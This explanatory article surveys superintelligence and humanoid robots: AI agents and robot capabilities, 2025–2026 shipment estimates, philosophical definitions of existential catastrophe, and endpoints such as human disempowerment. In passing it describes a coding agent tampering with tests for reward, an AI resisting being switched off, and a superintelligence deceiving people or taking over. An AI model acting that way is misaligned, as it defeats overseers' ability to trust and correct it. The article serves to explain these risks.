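# Could superintelligence or humanoid robots permanently destroy humanity's potential within our lifetimes?

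## Superintelligence and humanoid robots: what they are and where they stand

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. A humanoid robot is a machine shaped roughly like a person that can move around and handle objects in places built for people. No public AI system is yet a superintelligence. Tens of thousands of humanoid robots exist, but most are still clumsy. Some researchers fear that either technology, or both together, could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had.

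### AI models, agents and superintelligence

Most current AI systems use a model, a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question or a picture, into an output, such as an answer. The function contains billions of adjustable numbers, which developers set by training the model rather than by hand. During training, a program compares the model's output with an example, changes the numbers slightly so the next output fits better, and repeats this a huge number of times. Language models first learn to predict text this way. Developers then train them further by rewarding answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

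An AI agent is a model running in a loop with tools. A user sets a goal, and the model proposes an action, such as searching the web or running a program. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next action. An agent can repeat this loop for hours, and many agents can divide a job.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that humans do. Superintelligence is more capable still, though no sharp test separates the two. Both require a broad range of abilities, so a chess program that beats every human is neither.

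Alignment is the work of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intended, and an AI is misaligned when it pursues goals they did not intend. Misalignment arises because training rewards behaviour and does not write goals into the model directly. If a company rewards a coding agent whenever a program passes its tests, the agent may learn to repair programs or to tamper with the tests, since both earn the same reward. A robot that drops a plate while clearing the table is incompetent rather than misaligned, because it is pursuing the intended goal.

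In some fields AI now does work that no human had managed. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had found the solution in 88 hours, though the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In early December, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year (*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, LessWrong forum, 2026).

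AI also does some parts of AI research well. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended research tasks. The model designed the experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. Opus 5.5 used its computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task.

AI systems' abilities remain uneven, however. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, up from 2.5% for the best agent in October 2025. Despite this steep rise, a system that falls short on more than half of ordinary freelance jobs is not yet an AGI.

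### How a humanoid robot works

Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes the usual body as a torso, two arms, a head and often two legs. Motors called actuators turn electric current into movement at the joints. Cameras capture the surroundings, and other sensors measure the angle of each joint, the robot's balance and sometimes the pressure on its fingers.

Humanoid robots have a human shape because doors, stairs, shelves and tools already fit human bodies, so nobody has to rebuild a workplace around the robot. But a specialised machine will nearly always do an unchanging task faster and more cheaply, which is why factories have used robot arms for decades. Most of those arms repeat a programmed motion, such as making the same weld in the same place thousands of times a day.

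The software has changed. Many newer robots run a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. Figure, a Californian robot maker, describes one such model in *Helix*. New Equipment Digest's *Helix* explains the model's two parts in plain terms. The slower part interprets the scene and an instruction such as "Pick up the gasket". The faster part turns that interpretation into commands for 35 separate movements of the wrists, fingers, torso and head, and updates them 200 times a second. As the robot moves, the cameras take in the changed scene and the cycle repeats.

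These models learn much as language models do. Developers first train them broadly, on pictures and text, simulations, video or recorded robot movements, and then tune them on examples of a particular task. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, found that every leading company attempting the hardest tasks now trains its models this way. They cite a Toyota Research Institute comparison in which a broadly trained model matched or beat models trained for a single task on nearly every task, across 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones.

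The internet holds vast amounts of text but relatively little data on what hands feel and do. Robot makers therefore have to collect this data themselves, which explains much about where humanoids are used today.

### How many there are, and who makes them

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoids exist. For 2025, the research firm Omdia counted just over 13,000 shipped worldwide (Chan, 2026, *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year*). Counterpoint Research counted 16,000 installations (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*), and the International Data Corporation (IDC) gave a figure of about 18,000 (CGTN, 2026).

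The gap between estimates widened in 2026. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoid robot shipments in the first half of the year, while Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Chinese industry bodies gave much higher numbers for Chinese makers alone. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that the Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance claimed over 30,000. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that a national industry group under Zhang Feng claimed over 40,000.

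| Who counted | 2025 | January–June 2026 | January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia | over 13,000 | – | – |
| Counterpoint | 16,000 | over 22,000 | over 38,000 |
| IDC | about 18,000 | – | – |
| Smart Analytics Global | – | about 19,100 | about 35,600 |
| Scene Application Alliance (Chinese makers only) | – | over 30,000 | – |
| Zhang Feng's industry group (Chinese makers only) | – | over 40,000 | – |

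The estimates disagree partly because they count different things. The Chinese maker Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215. The Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) noted that Morgan Stanley's forecasts cover only sales to outside customers, which leaves out prototypes, trials before an order and robots that makers keep for their own use. Definitions of "humanoid" also vary. AgiBot, the largest maker, sells full-size, half-size and wheeled versions, and IDC classed only 1,300 of its roughly 5,200 robots in 2025 as full-size. Zhang's group did not disclose its method, so its figure deserves less weight.

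Most of the difference between Counterpoint's and Smart Analytics Global's shipment estimates for the first half of 2026 comes from two companies, AgiBot (9,700 against 8,400) and Unitree (over 7,000 against 5,900). Their estimates for the first nine months are within about 7% of each other. Makers probably shipped between 35,000 and 40,000 humanoids from January to September, more than double the number for all of 2025. For comparison, Amazon alone runs over a million warehouse robots, most of them with little autonomy.

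About 97% of humanoid robots come from China, Smart Analytics Global estimates. In the third quarter AgiBot held 28.8% of the market, Unitree 26.1% and UBTech 19.8%, according to Counterpoint figures in Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026). The well-known American makers had only small shares in 2025, with Figure at 2% and Agility Robotics and Tesla at 1% each, according to Omdia figures published by Robotics & Automation News (2026). Tesla aims to make its first deliveries to outside customers around the end of 2027.

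### What they do, and what they do badly

Fewer than one in five humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, or about 4,000, went to industrial work, according to Counterpoint's breakdown, the most detailed available. Manufacturing accounted for 13% of shipments and warehousing for 5%. Service and guidance, such as greeting visitors or fetching goods in a pharmacy, made up 19%. Performance, research and data collection together made up more than 60%. In data collection, robots carry out tasks mainly so that developers can record the movements and train models on them.

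Smart Analytics Global puts "industrial and commercial" uses at more than 70%, whereas Counterpoint's factory, warehouse and service robots add up to only 37%. Smart Analytics Global must be counting as commercial many robots that Counterpoint lists under performance or data. AgiBot's own figures support the lower estimate. An executive said the company had sold more than 20,000 robots and had more than 1,000 working in Chinese factories, or around 5%. Much of the growth in the third quarter came from shops, theme parks and public transport, and Counterpoint's Ethan Qi described factory and warehouse use as still mostly experimental, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров*.

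Some humanoid robots are doing real factory work, though. Agility's robot Digit has logged more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites, by the company's count, and has moved over 100,000 plastic boxes at one warehouse near Atlanta with about 98% accuracy. AgiBot needed about four months to get its first workstation running on one production line, but only one to two weeks for each later copy, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). The setup time for later copies matters more for how quickly robots could spread, because a skill that one robot has learned can be transferred to others as software.

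Hands are the weakest part of humanoid robots. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) gives the example of separating two pieces of fabric, where too much force distorts the cloth and too little fails to grip it. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain reviewed a list of such tasks, considering the best robot of any shape for each. No robot had attempted to connect the cables inside a computer case. The closest any had come to assembling flat-pack furniture was holding planks in place while a person screwed them together. One robot could turn a key in a lock, about five times more slowly than a human, but nobody had shown it working with a different lock. Its developer's robots averaged about 52% success on a set of similar challenges.

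Robots do far better when the task is simple and the surroundings stay fixed. Amazon's Vulcan, a stationary, non-humanoid arm, picks items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed, and roboticists put the reliability of such warehouse systems above 99%. The battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug in flexible cables with 99% reliability. Rivière and Denain conclude that the main obstacle is transfer, or handling new objects and places without extensive retraining. In *π0.5* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence had already ranked this problem above agility and dexterity.

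Robots can partly offset their slowness by working longer hours. They typically take three to ten times as long as people, and Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reported in August 2026 that carmakers' humanoids were still slower than their human colleagues. But a robot that takes four times as long as a person and works 20 hours a day does five hours of human work. Unreliability is harder to offset because errors compound. If a job has ten steps and the robot has an independent 95% chance of getting each one right, it completes the whole job correctly only about 60% of the time.

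The newest evidence on reliability comes from Figure, which in September 2026 published results from tests of Helix 2.5, a later version of its model, in 30 homes new to the robots. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. They succeeded in 56% of trials, Salvador (2026) reported in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, while a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour succeeded in 9%. Figure was testing its own product, and a robot that fails at nearly half its chores is of limited use. Still, the jump from 9% to 56% suggests that part of the transfer problem is a shortage of data, which companies can collect with more money and more robots.

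### Three cases

AI is thus much further along in intellectual work than in physical work, and the two may not advance together. This creates three possible cases with different dangers.

One case is a superintelligence without bodies of its own, which could act only through computers, networks and people it persuaded, paid or deceived. Late 2026 looks more like an early stage of this case than of the other two, since agents already solve famous problems in mathematics while robots have trouble handling towels. It is unclear how much such an AI could do to the world, and for how long, while humans still ran the power stations and chip factories.

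Another is a world of capable robots without a superintelligence. Machines would do most physical work, including policing and fighting, under the direction of people or fairly ordinary software. Any danger would come mainly from who commanded the robots and what happened to the workers they replaced, and would not require an AI with hostile goals or great intelligence.

In the third case, a superintelligence controls a large population of capable robots. Only this combination could clearly produce self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machines that could survive and grow without any humans, because something has to mine ore, repair power lines and build more robots. The robots would not have to be humanoid, since arms, vehicles and drones would serve as well wherever they could do the job. Chan reports that, by some measures, the United States currently leads in the AI that controls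 robots, while China leads in hardware and mass production.

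## What counts as an existential catastrophe

A superintelligence might kill everyone. An army of obedient robots might keep one government in power forever while billions of people lived on. Either outcome could destroy nearly all of humanity's potential, so researchers call both existential catastrophes. An existential risk is the chance of such a catastrophe. The research group Convergence Analysis notes that writers often confuse the risk with the catastrophe, for instance by describing a pandemic as "causing an existential risk" when they mean that it might cause the catastrophe.

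Global catastrophes are a wider category, covering anything that seriously damages human well-being around the world. A pandemic that killed two billion people would qualify, but it would be existential only if humanity never recovered.

Existential catastrophe is hard to define exactly, and philosophers have revised the definition several times since 2002. Many of the borderline cases involve a worldwide tyranny that may or may not last.

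### Extinction alone

The simplest definition equates existential catastrophe with human extinction. It is easy to understand, and *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) recommends the term "extinction risk" for anyone who means only extinction.

Human extinction is too broad as a general definition of existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy, so only premature extinction can be the catastrophe. The end of *Homo sapiens* as a biological species is also not always a disaster, since people might evolve into something else that flourishes, though which successors would be good enough is a separate question. Greaves therefore narrows the definition to the premature extinction of intelligent,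 sentient life that originated on Earth.

Even this version leaves out every disaster that has survivors. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to stop any rebellion, leaving no chance of escape. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up enough ash to prevent farming for decades and everyone dies.

Most of the damage in this story came with the takeover, which left humanity with no prospect of anything better until some accident wiped it out. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the volcanic eruption thousands of years later. The date matters in practice because anyone hoping to save the future would have had to act before the regime took power.

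### Lost potential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is a personal risk that the victim can endure. A fatal crash is a personal risk that he called terminal, and so is a lifetime in prison, because a prisoner who will never be released has lost most of what life could have offered. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning the bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style empire that covered the world for ten years would be horrible, but Bostrom classed it as endurable because humanity could eventually recover.

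In 2013 he changed the wording to "premature extinction" and the permanent and drastic destruction of potential "for desirable future development". "Premature" excludes extinction caused by the eventual end of the universe. "Desirable" makes clear that size and power are not enough, since a civilisation could spread across the galaxy and still be miserable.

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, shortened the definition to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which covers extinction too. In passages that Convergence Analysis quotes, he includes cases with some remote chance of recovery, so long as "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains", and he deliberately leaves the threshold vague. He also includes losses that nobody would feel as a disaster. If humanity could become far better off than it is, freezing the world in its present state for ever would be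 an existential catastrophe. Ord compares this to parents who decide not to educate their child. The child does not suffer straight away, but may have lost a great deal for life.

Bostrom's definition gives no clear answer when a loss is probably but not certainly permanent. In another of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's cases, a totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping. If the takeover does not count as an existential catastrophe, the definition omits the kind of event that people worried about existential risk want to prevent. If it does count and humanity later escapes, the loss was not permanent after all, and people would have to stop calling the takeover an existential catastrophe even though they had been right to fear it.

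What counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what "potential" means, and Greaves considers three meanings. One is the value of the best future that is still possible. She tests this on a dictatorship that has about a 99% chance of lasting until humanity dies out. Potential in this sense has barely fallen, because the remaining 1% chance of overthrow keeps the best future possible. If the definition is taken literally, even extinction might not reduce potential, since physics allows a freak quantum fluctuation to reassemble humanity atom by atom.

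Greaves also rejects defining potential as how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible course of action. Many of the feared catastrophes, including permanent dictatorship, happen because people act badly, and a definition that assumes good behaviour leaves them out. Her remaining option is to weight the value of every possible future by its probability, which makes "potential" another name for expected value.

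### Lost expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Expected value is the average of the values of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, so a ticket with a 10% chance of winning £50 has an expected value of £5. "Value" in the definition means whatever is worth caring about, so people with different moral views can share the definition but disagree about which events meet it.

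Greaves considers a definition on which an event is an existential catastrophe if it actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's value. Under this definition, nobody could be sure at the time whether an event qualified. For example, shortly after an AI-backed dictatorship took over the world, even the best-informed observer could say only that an existential catastrophe had probably occurred.

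Trivial acts could also qualify. Suppose someone helps a stranger across a road, and the delay changes who later meets whom and which children are born. A century later, a descendant of one of those children founds a permanent tyranny. Judged by its results, the help was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this odd but doesn't think it is reason enough to reject the definition, because nobody could have foreseen the result and refusing to help was just as likely to lead to disaster. She considers the wait-and-see definition a reasonable alternative, though she prefers one based on expected value.

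She also settles what the "large fraction" is a fraction of. Her benchmark is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity. An event is an existential catastrophe if it removes more than a set fraction of the expected value that immediate extinction would remove. In symbols, slightly simplified from hers:

E(V) − E_C(V) > α × [E(V) − E_X(V)]

V is the value of the future. E(V) is its expected value as things stand, E_C(V) is its expected value if the event C happens, and E_X(V) is its expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately. The threshold α is a fraction below 1. Greaves suggests 90% but says 50% would also be reasonable, since the everyday idea of an existential catastrophe is vague.

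An example shows how much depends on α. Suppose immediate extinction has a value of 0, the future has an expected value of 80, and a totalitarian regime then takes over the world. For simplicity, suppose also that the future is worth 0 if the regime lasts and 80 if humanity escapes it. The expected value after the takeover is then 80 multiplied by the chance of escape.

| Chance of escape | Expected value after takeover | Share lost | Existential catastrophe at α = 0.5? | At α = 0.9? |
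|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 | 99% | Yes | Yes |
| 5% | 4 | 95% | Yes | Yes |
| 30% | 24 | 70% | Yes | No |
| 60% | 48 | 40% | No | No |

If the chance of escape is 5%, the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe whether α is 0.5 or 0.9. If the chance is 30%, it counts at 0.5 but not at 0.9, although the prospects for the future have fallen by more than two thirds. Defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of "most" of the future's value in effect sets α at 0.5. Ord's phrase "very little remains" suggests a value closer to 0.9.

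The quality of life under the regime matters as much as the chance of escape. If the regime allowed people a future worth 16, the takeover with a 5% chance of escape would leave an expected value of 19.2 (5% of 80 plus 95% of 16), a loss of 76%, which no longer passes the stricter threshold. If the regime were worse than extinction, with a value of −40, a 30% chance of escape would still leave an expected value of −4. The loss would be 105%, so the takeover would be worse than everyone dying painlessly.

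Defining existential catastrophe by expected value also resolves the problem of later escapes. The takeover with a 5% chance of escape is an existential catastrophe when it happens, whatever comes afterwards. If people do escape, the expected value rises from 4 back to 80. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. If escape becomes impossible, the expected value falls from 4 to 0, which they count as another existential catastrophe because humanity has lost nearly all of what it had left.

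This affects how to read estimates of existential risk. A 10% chance of such a takeover is a 10% existential risk under the expected-value definition. But humanity escapes the regime in one case out of twenty, so the chance of losing the future to it is 9.5%. The gap would be larger for regimes that were easier to overthrow.

Greaves's preferred definition of an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. Greaves adds the condition of permanence because of a deliberately unrealistic case. A powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, more than are expected to live after 2200, and tortures them all. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal. The total loss could be as great as that from extinction, so the inequality alone would count the case as existential. The permanence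 condition excludes it but keeps the disasters that people actually fear, which would lower the value of the whole future.

### Learning of a catastrophe and causing one

The inequality compares the future's expected value as things stand with its expected value if some event happens. There are two ways to calculate the second value, and they can give opposite answers. Greaves illustrates the difference with a case called "secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for nearly everyone. A resistance forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. Only the dictatorship's inner circle knows that powerful AI has made the regime impossible to remove, until one day the public finds out.

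Intuitively, the takeover was the catastrophe, and the discovery only revealed it. The usual way of updating probabilities, called conditioning, does not give that answer. It keeps only the possibilities in which an event happens and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 100%.

Suppose that, before the discovery, the public's evidence supports a 30% chance of escape, which makes the future worth 24 on the scale used above. When strong evidence of a lock-in appears, the world is nearly always locked in. Once the public conditions on that evidence, the chance of escape drops to almost nothing, and the expected value drops from 24 to about 0. Immediate extinction would have reduced it by the same 24. The discovery therefore passes the test at any threshold and counts as an existential catastrophe, even though it only reveals the lock-in and does not cause it.

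Greaves prefers a method called counterfactual imaging, which considers every possible world and changes each one only as much as is needed for the event to happen. Here, the public learns the truth in worlds with a real lock-in and receives misleading evidence in worlds where the regime can still fall. Finding evidence of a lock-in does not create one, so the chance of escape stays at 30% and the expected value stays at 24. The locked-in takeover itself, judged from before it happened, still reduces expected value by the full 80, because it causes the bleak future. Greaves takes the method from causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they would cause rather than what they indicate.

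She admits that calling the discovery a catastrophe would probably do no practical harm, since nobody could make the bad news less likely without also making good news less likely. But the distinction helps to date a catastrophe. Ord, as quoted by Convergence Analysis, dates disasters with delayed effects by their point of no return, the moment after which humans can no longer prevent the loss. If people lost the ability to switch off a hostile AI, the existential catastrophe would happen that day, even if nobody noticed for years.

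Greaves uses evidential probabilities, meaning those that the available evidence supports, which fits how people talk about risk. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That later turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time, because the people deciding had to go by what they knew.

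Evidential probabilities create a puzzle about past events, however. If a permanent tyranny had begun in 2010 and everyone had known it since, a person judging in 2023 would already have taken it into account. Supposing it happened would change nothing, so the inequality would show no loss. Greaves replies that an event should be judged on the evidence from before it occurred.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead use objective probabilities, which do not depend on what anyone knows. The chance of recovering from a secret lock-in is close to zero from the start, so this approach places the loss at the takeover without using imaging. But it is hard to say which chances these are. If the laws of physics fix everything in advance, the future that actually happens always had a probability of 100%, and no event changes that. Greaves thinks the chances could instead be those used in ordinary descriptions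 of politics and society, such as President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and even. She mildly prefers evidential probabilities because nobody has settled which level of description is right.

### Permanent losses that fall below the threshold

Any threshold leaves some permanent damage outside the definition. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, illustrates this with a hypothetical in which small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone, and the chance of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would cut that chance to zero, but it would also be more authoritarian and less diverse, and would make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time.

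If a surviving free civilisation is worth 100, refusing the world government has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has an expected value of 95, so refusing is better. But a 5% loss is far too small to count as an existential catastrophe, so a government that cared only about reducing existential risk would accept.

Bostrom wrote that the concept works best when likely futures fall into two sharply separate groups, very good and very bad. The Forethought paper argues that they probably do not. An immortal dictator could choose almost any kind of society, from wonderful to hellish. Rival groups might divide up space and use their shares well or badly, which would leave the total value anywhere in between. This is a good reason not to treat existential risk as the only thing that matters about the long-term future, but a much weaker reason to abandon the category, because a loss of 95%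 is still nineteen times as large as a loss of 5%.

### Bostrom's four classes

Bostrom also classified existential catastrophes by how far humanity develops before it loses its potential. In 2002 he called the classes bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. By 2013 he had given them plainer names and changed their boundaries somewhat, basing them on technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation has nearly all the productive power and control over nature that it could ever achieve.

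Human extinction means humanity dies out before reaching that stage. In an example from Bostrom's 2002 paper, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. It may collapse and fail to rebuild, or progress may level off above today's standard. An AI example would be a world government that used automated surveillance to enforce a permanent ban on new technology, though daily life under it might be quite comfortable.

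Flawed realisation means that humanity reaches technological maturity in a form that is dismal and beyond repair. One of Ord's examples of dystopias that people might want fits this class well. In it, humanity deliberately replaces itself with machines that cannot feel, without realising how much less valuable they are. Their civilisation could be rich, peaceful and technologically advanced, but none of its members could enjoy it.

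The last class, subsequent ruination, covers futures that start well and are later ruined. For example, people and AI systems might build a flourishing, technologically mature society together. Competition could then gradually favour AI systems that devoted no resources to art, friendship or happiness, until none of these remained.

### Three endpoints in debates about AI

Bostrom's classes depend on how much technology humanity acquires, but arguments about AI are more often about who survives and who is in charge. Ord's categories fit these arguments better: extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) keeps extinction and collapse but replaces dystopia with permanent human disempowerment.

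Human extinction means that no living human remains. A disaster that killed billions would not meet this definition if anyone survived, and one that left the survivors unable to have children would not meet it until the last of them died. People live in widely scattered places, and some depend little on modern infrastructure, so an AI that could wreck the world's institutions would still need some further means of reaching everyone to cause extinction.

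In an irreversible collapse, people survive but permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a civilisation with a worthwhile future. Recovery does not require recreating today's states or technologies. The death toll is a poor guide to whether a collapse is irreversible, because two disasters could kill the same number of people while only one destroyed the knowledge and cooperation needed to rebuild. Even a long collapse may be reversible, since survivors who had not recovered after 300 years might still do so after 500.

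Permanent disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose any real say over the future, even though they might be numerous, healthy and rich. This could happen gradually, without a sudden disaster, if people handed over one decision after another to AI systems, each time for a sensible reason, until they could no longer take the decisions back. Delegation alone does not disempower people. For example, people who let software run a power grid still have a say as long as they can change its goals or replace it.

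Evidence for one endpoint does not carry over to the others. An experiment in which an AI agent resisted being switched off would bear on disempowerment, but would show little about whether AI could kill everyone, including people in remote villages. Proof that AI could help make a deadly virus would bear on extinction and collapse, but would not show that any AI would take control.

Sienicki and Sienicki are also stricter about permanence than Greaves or Ord. They define an endpoint as something that has happened, and they don't treat a collapse as irreversible just because the chance of recovery is low. Greaves would count a dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow as an existential catastrophe from its first day. The strict approach is better for describing how a story ended, while the expected-value approach is more useful to people who still have to decide what to prevent.

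Disempowerment fits least neatly under the general definition, because humanity could lose control of the future without the future losing much of its value. Suppose AI systems took over permanently but ran the world well, so that the future was worth 60 instead of 80. The loss would be 25%, below both of Greaves's thresholds. Someone who thinks self-government is a large part of what makes a human future worthwhile would put the loss much higher. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a much worse version, in which a misaligned superintelligence creates a future of almost no value but conserves humans, as humans have conserved giant pandas. That would be an existential catastrophe under any of the broader definitions, even though the species survived.

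A permanent human dictatorship is also hard to classify, because a few people would still steer the future while everyone else had lost any say in it. Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how influence must be distributed among people for humanity to count as keeping it. If nearly everyone has permanently lost their influence, it seems more natural to call humanity disempowered than to say it still rules through a few people.

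The endpoints can also overlap or follow one another, as when a disempowered population later dies out, so their probabilities cannot simply be added. If each of the three endpoints had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 30% if no two could occur together, about 27% if they were independent, and 10% if they always occurred together.

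## Whose potential is at stake, and why its loss would be bad

If a superintelligence replaced all humans and then built a thriving civilisation of its own, some people would call that the end of humanity and others would call it humanity's next generation. They could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether it was an existential catastrophe, because the usual definitions don't specify who belongs to humanity or what makes its future valuable.

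### Who counts as humanity

In the narrowest sense, "humanity" means the species *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom uses the word more broadly, to mean all intelligent life that began on Earth. Ord, whom Convergence Analysis quotes, includes any new moral agents (beings that can respond to moral reasons) that humans create. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill include any descendants, even non-biological ones, whose moral status (how much they matter for their own sake) is at least comparable to ours.

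If AIs replace people, whether humanity is extinct depends on which of these definitions we use. If the AIs are conscious and flourish, humanity in the broader senses may survive the extinction of *Homo sapiens*, even if the AIs killed everyone. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) points out that under the broader definitions, the killing would resemble a genocide more than human extinction. So when two people both say "we should avoid human extinction", one may hope to preserve the species and the other to build its replacement.

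If the AIs feel nothing, Bostrom's wording still implies that humanity survives, because the AIs are intelligent and come from Earth. But he could call the outcome a catastrophe, since his definition also covers the loss of desirable development. Greaves addresses the case more directly by requiring successors to be sentient (able to feel) as well as intelligent. She allows one exception, because unfeeling AIs might create huge numbers of other beings with good lives, which could make the future valuable. In practice, it would be hard to tell whether the AIs were sentient, because scientists have no agreed test for consciousness in a machine.

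Humans might also live in comfort while AI systems decide everything important, or stay in charge but settle for a small part of what was possible. *Homo sapiens* survives in both cases, so whether either is a catastrophe depends on why losing humanity's potential would be bad, not on how we define humanity.

### The people alive now

Disputes about AI risk are seldom about whether extinction would be bad. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly over forecasts and what would cause what. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures.

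The least controversial reason to think extinction would be bad is that a disaster would kill people who want to go on living. Even most philosophers who would prefer a world without humans accept this. David Benatar, for example, thinks it would be better if humanity died out, but only through people choosing not to have children.

Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. On a simple person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. On this view, preventing future generations from existing does not make extinction worse, because people who never exist cannot be harmed by missing out on life.

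The harm is still vast. More than eight billion people are alive, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts their average remaining life expectancy at about 40 years. Killing them all tomorrow would take at least 320 billion years of life from them. At the present rate of about 170,000 deaths a day, it would take nearly 130 years for that many people to die. A 1% chance of such a disaster amounts to an expected 80 million early deaths.

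Torres holds that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early death it involves. If an AI persuaded everyone, by honest argument, to have no more children, and humanity died out over 120 years, Torres would see little to object to. But a violent extinction could be worse than its death toll suggests, because people could no longer comfort each other, as they often do in trouble, by saying that it isn't the end of the world.

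Putting living people first does not always favour caution, though. Bostrom's 2026 paper considers only the interests of people who already exist. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. If launching it immediately had a probability x of killing everyone, the launch would raise average life expectancy whenever

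(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%. When Bostrom assumes that the risk declines as safety research advances, waiting is often better than launching immediately, but the best delay is usually under ten years.

The 97% figure rests on the assumption that a small chance of an immensely long life makes up for almost certain death. Someone who cared only about the next 100 years would set the limit at about 60%. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He also objects that the calculation leaves out future generations, whom many people care about, and that nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Extinction is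 a vast harm on a person-affecting view, but that view does not settle how much risk is worth taking to cure ageing.

### The people who might live later

On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the most well-being, added up over everyone who ever lives, so it is a loss if a happy person never comes into existence. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that if humanity lasted another 10 million years, with a constant population and 100-year lifetimes, about 500 trillion people would live, or around 60,000 for each person alive today. Some later estimates, which assume that digital people will live in computers across the reachable universe, are as high as 10^58 people.

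Numbers like these led the philosopher Derek Parfit to compare three outcomes: peace, a disaster that kills 99% of people, and a disaster that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third was much greater than the difference between the first and second, because only the third also prevents all future generations from existing.

The total view has consequences that many people reject. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian philosopher who accepted it, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes", even though it need not hurt anyone. The view also implies that a big enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with wonderful lives.

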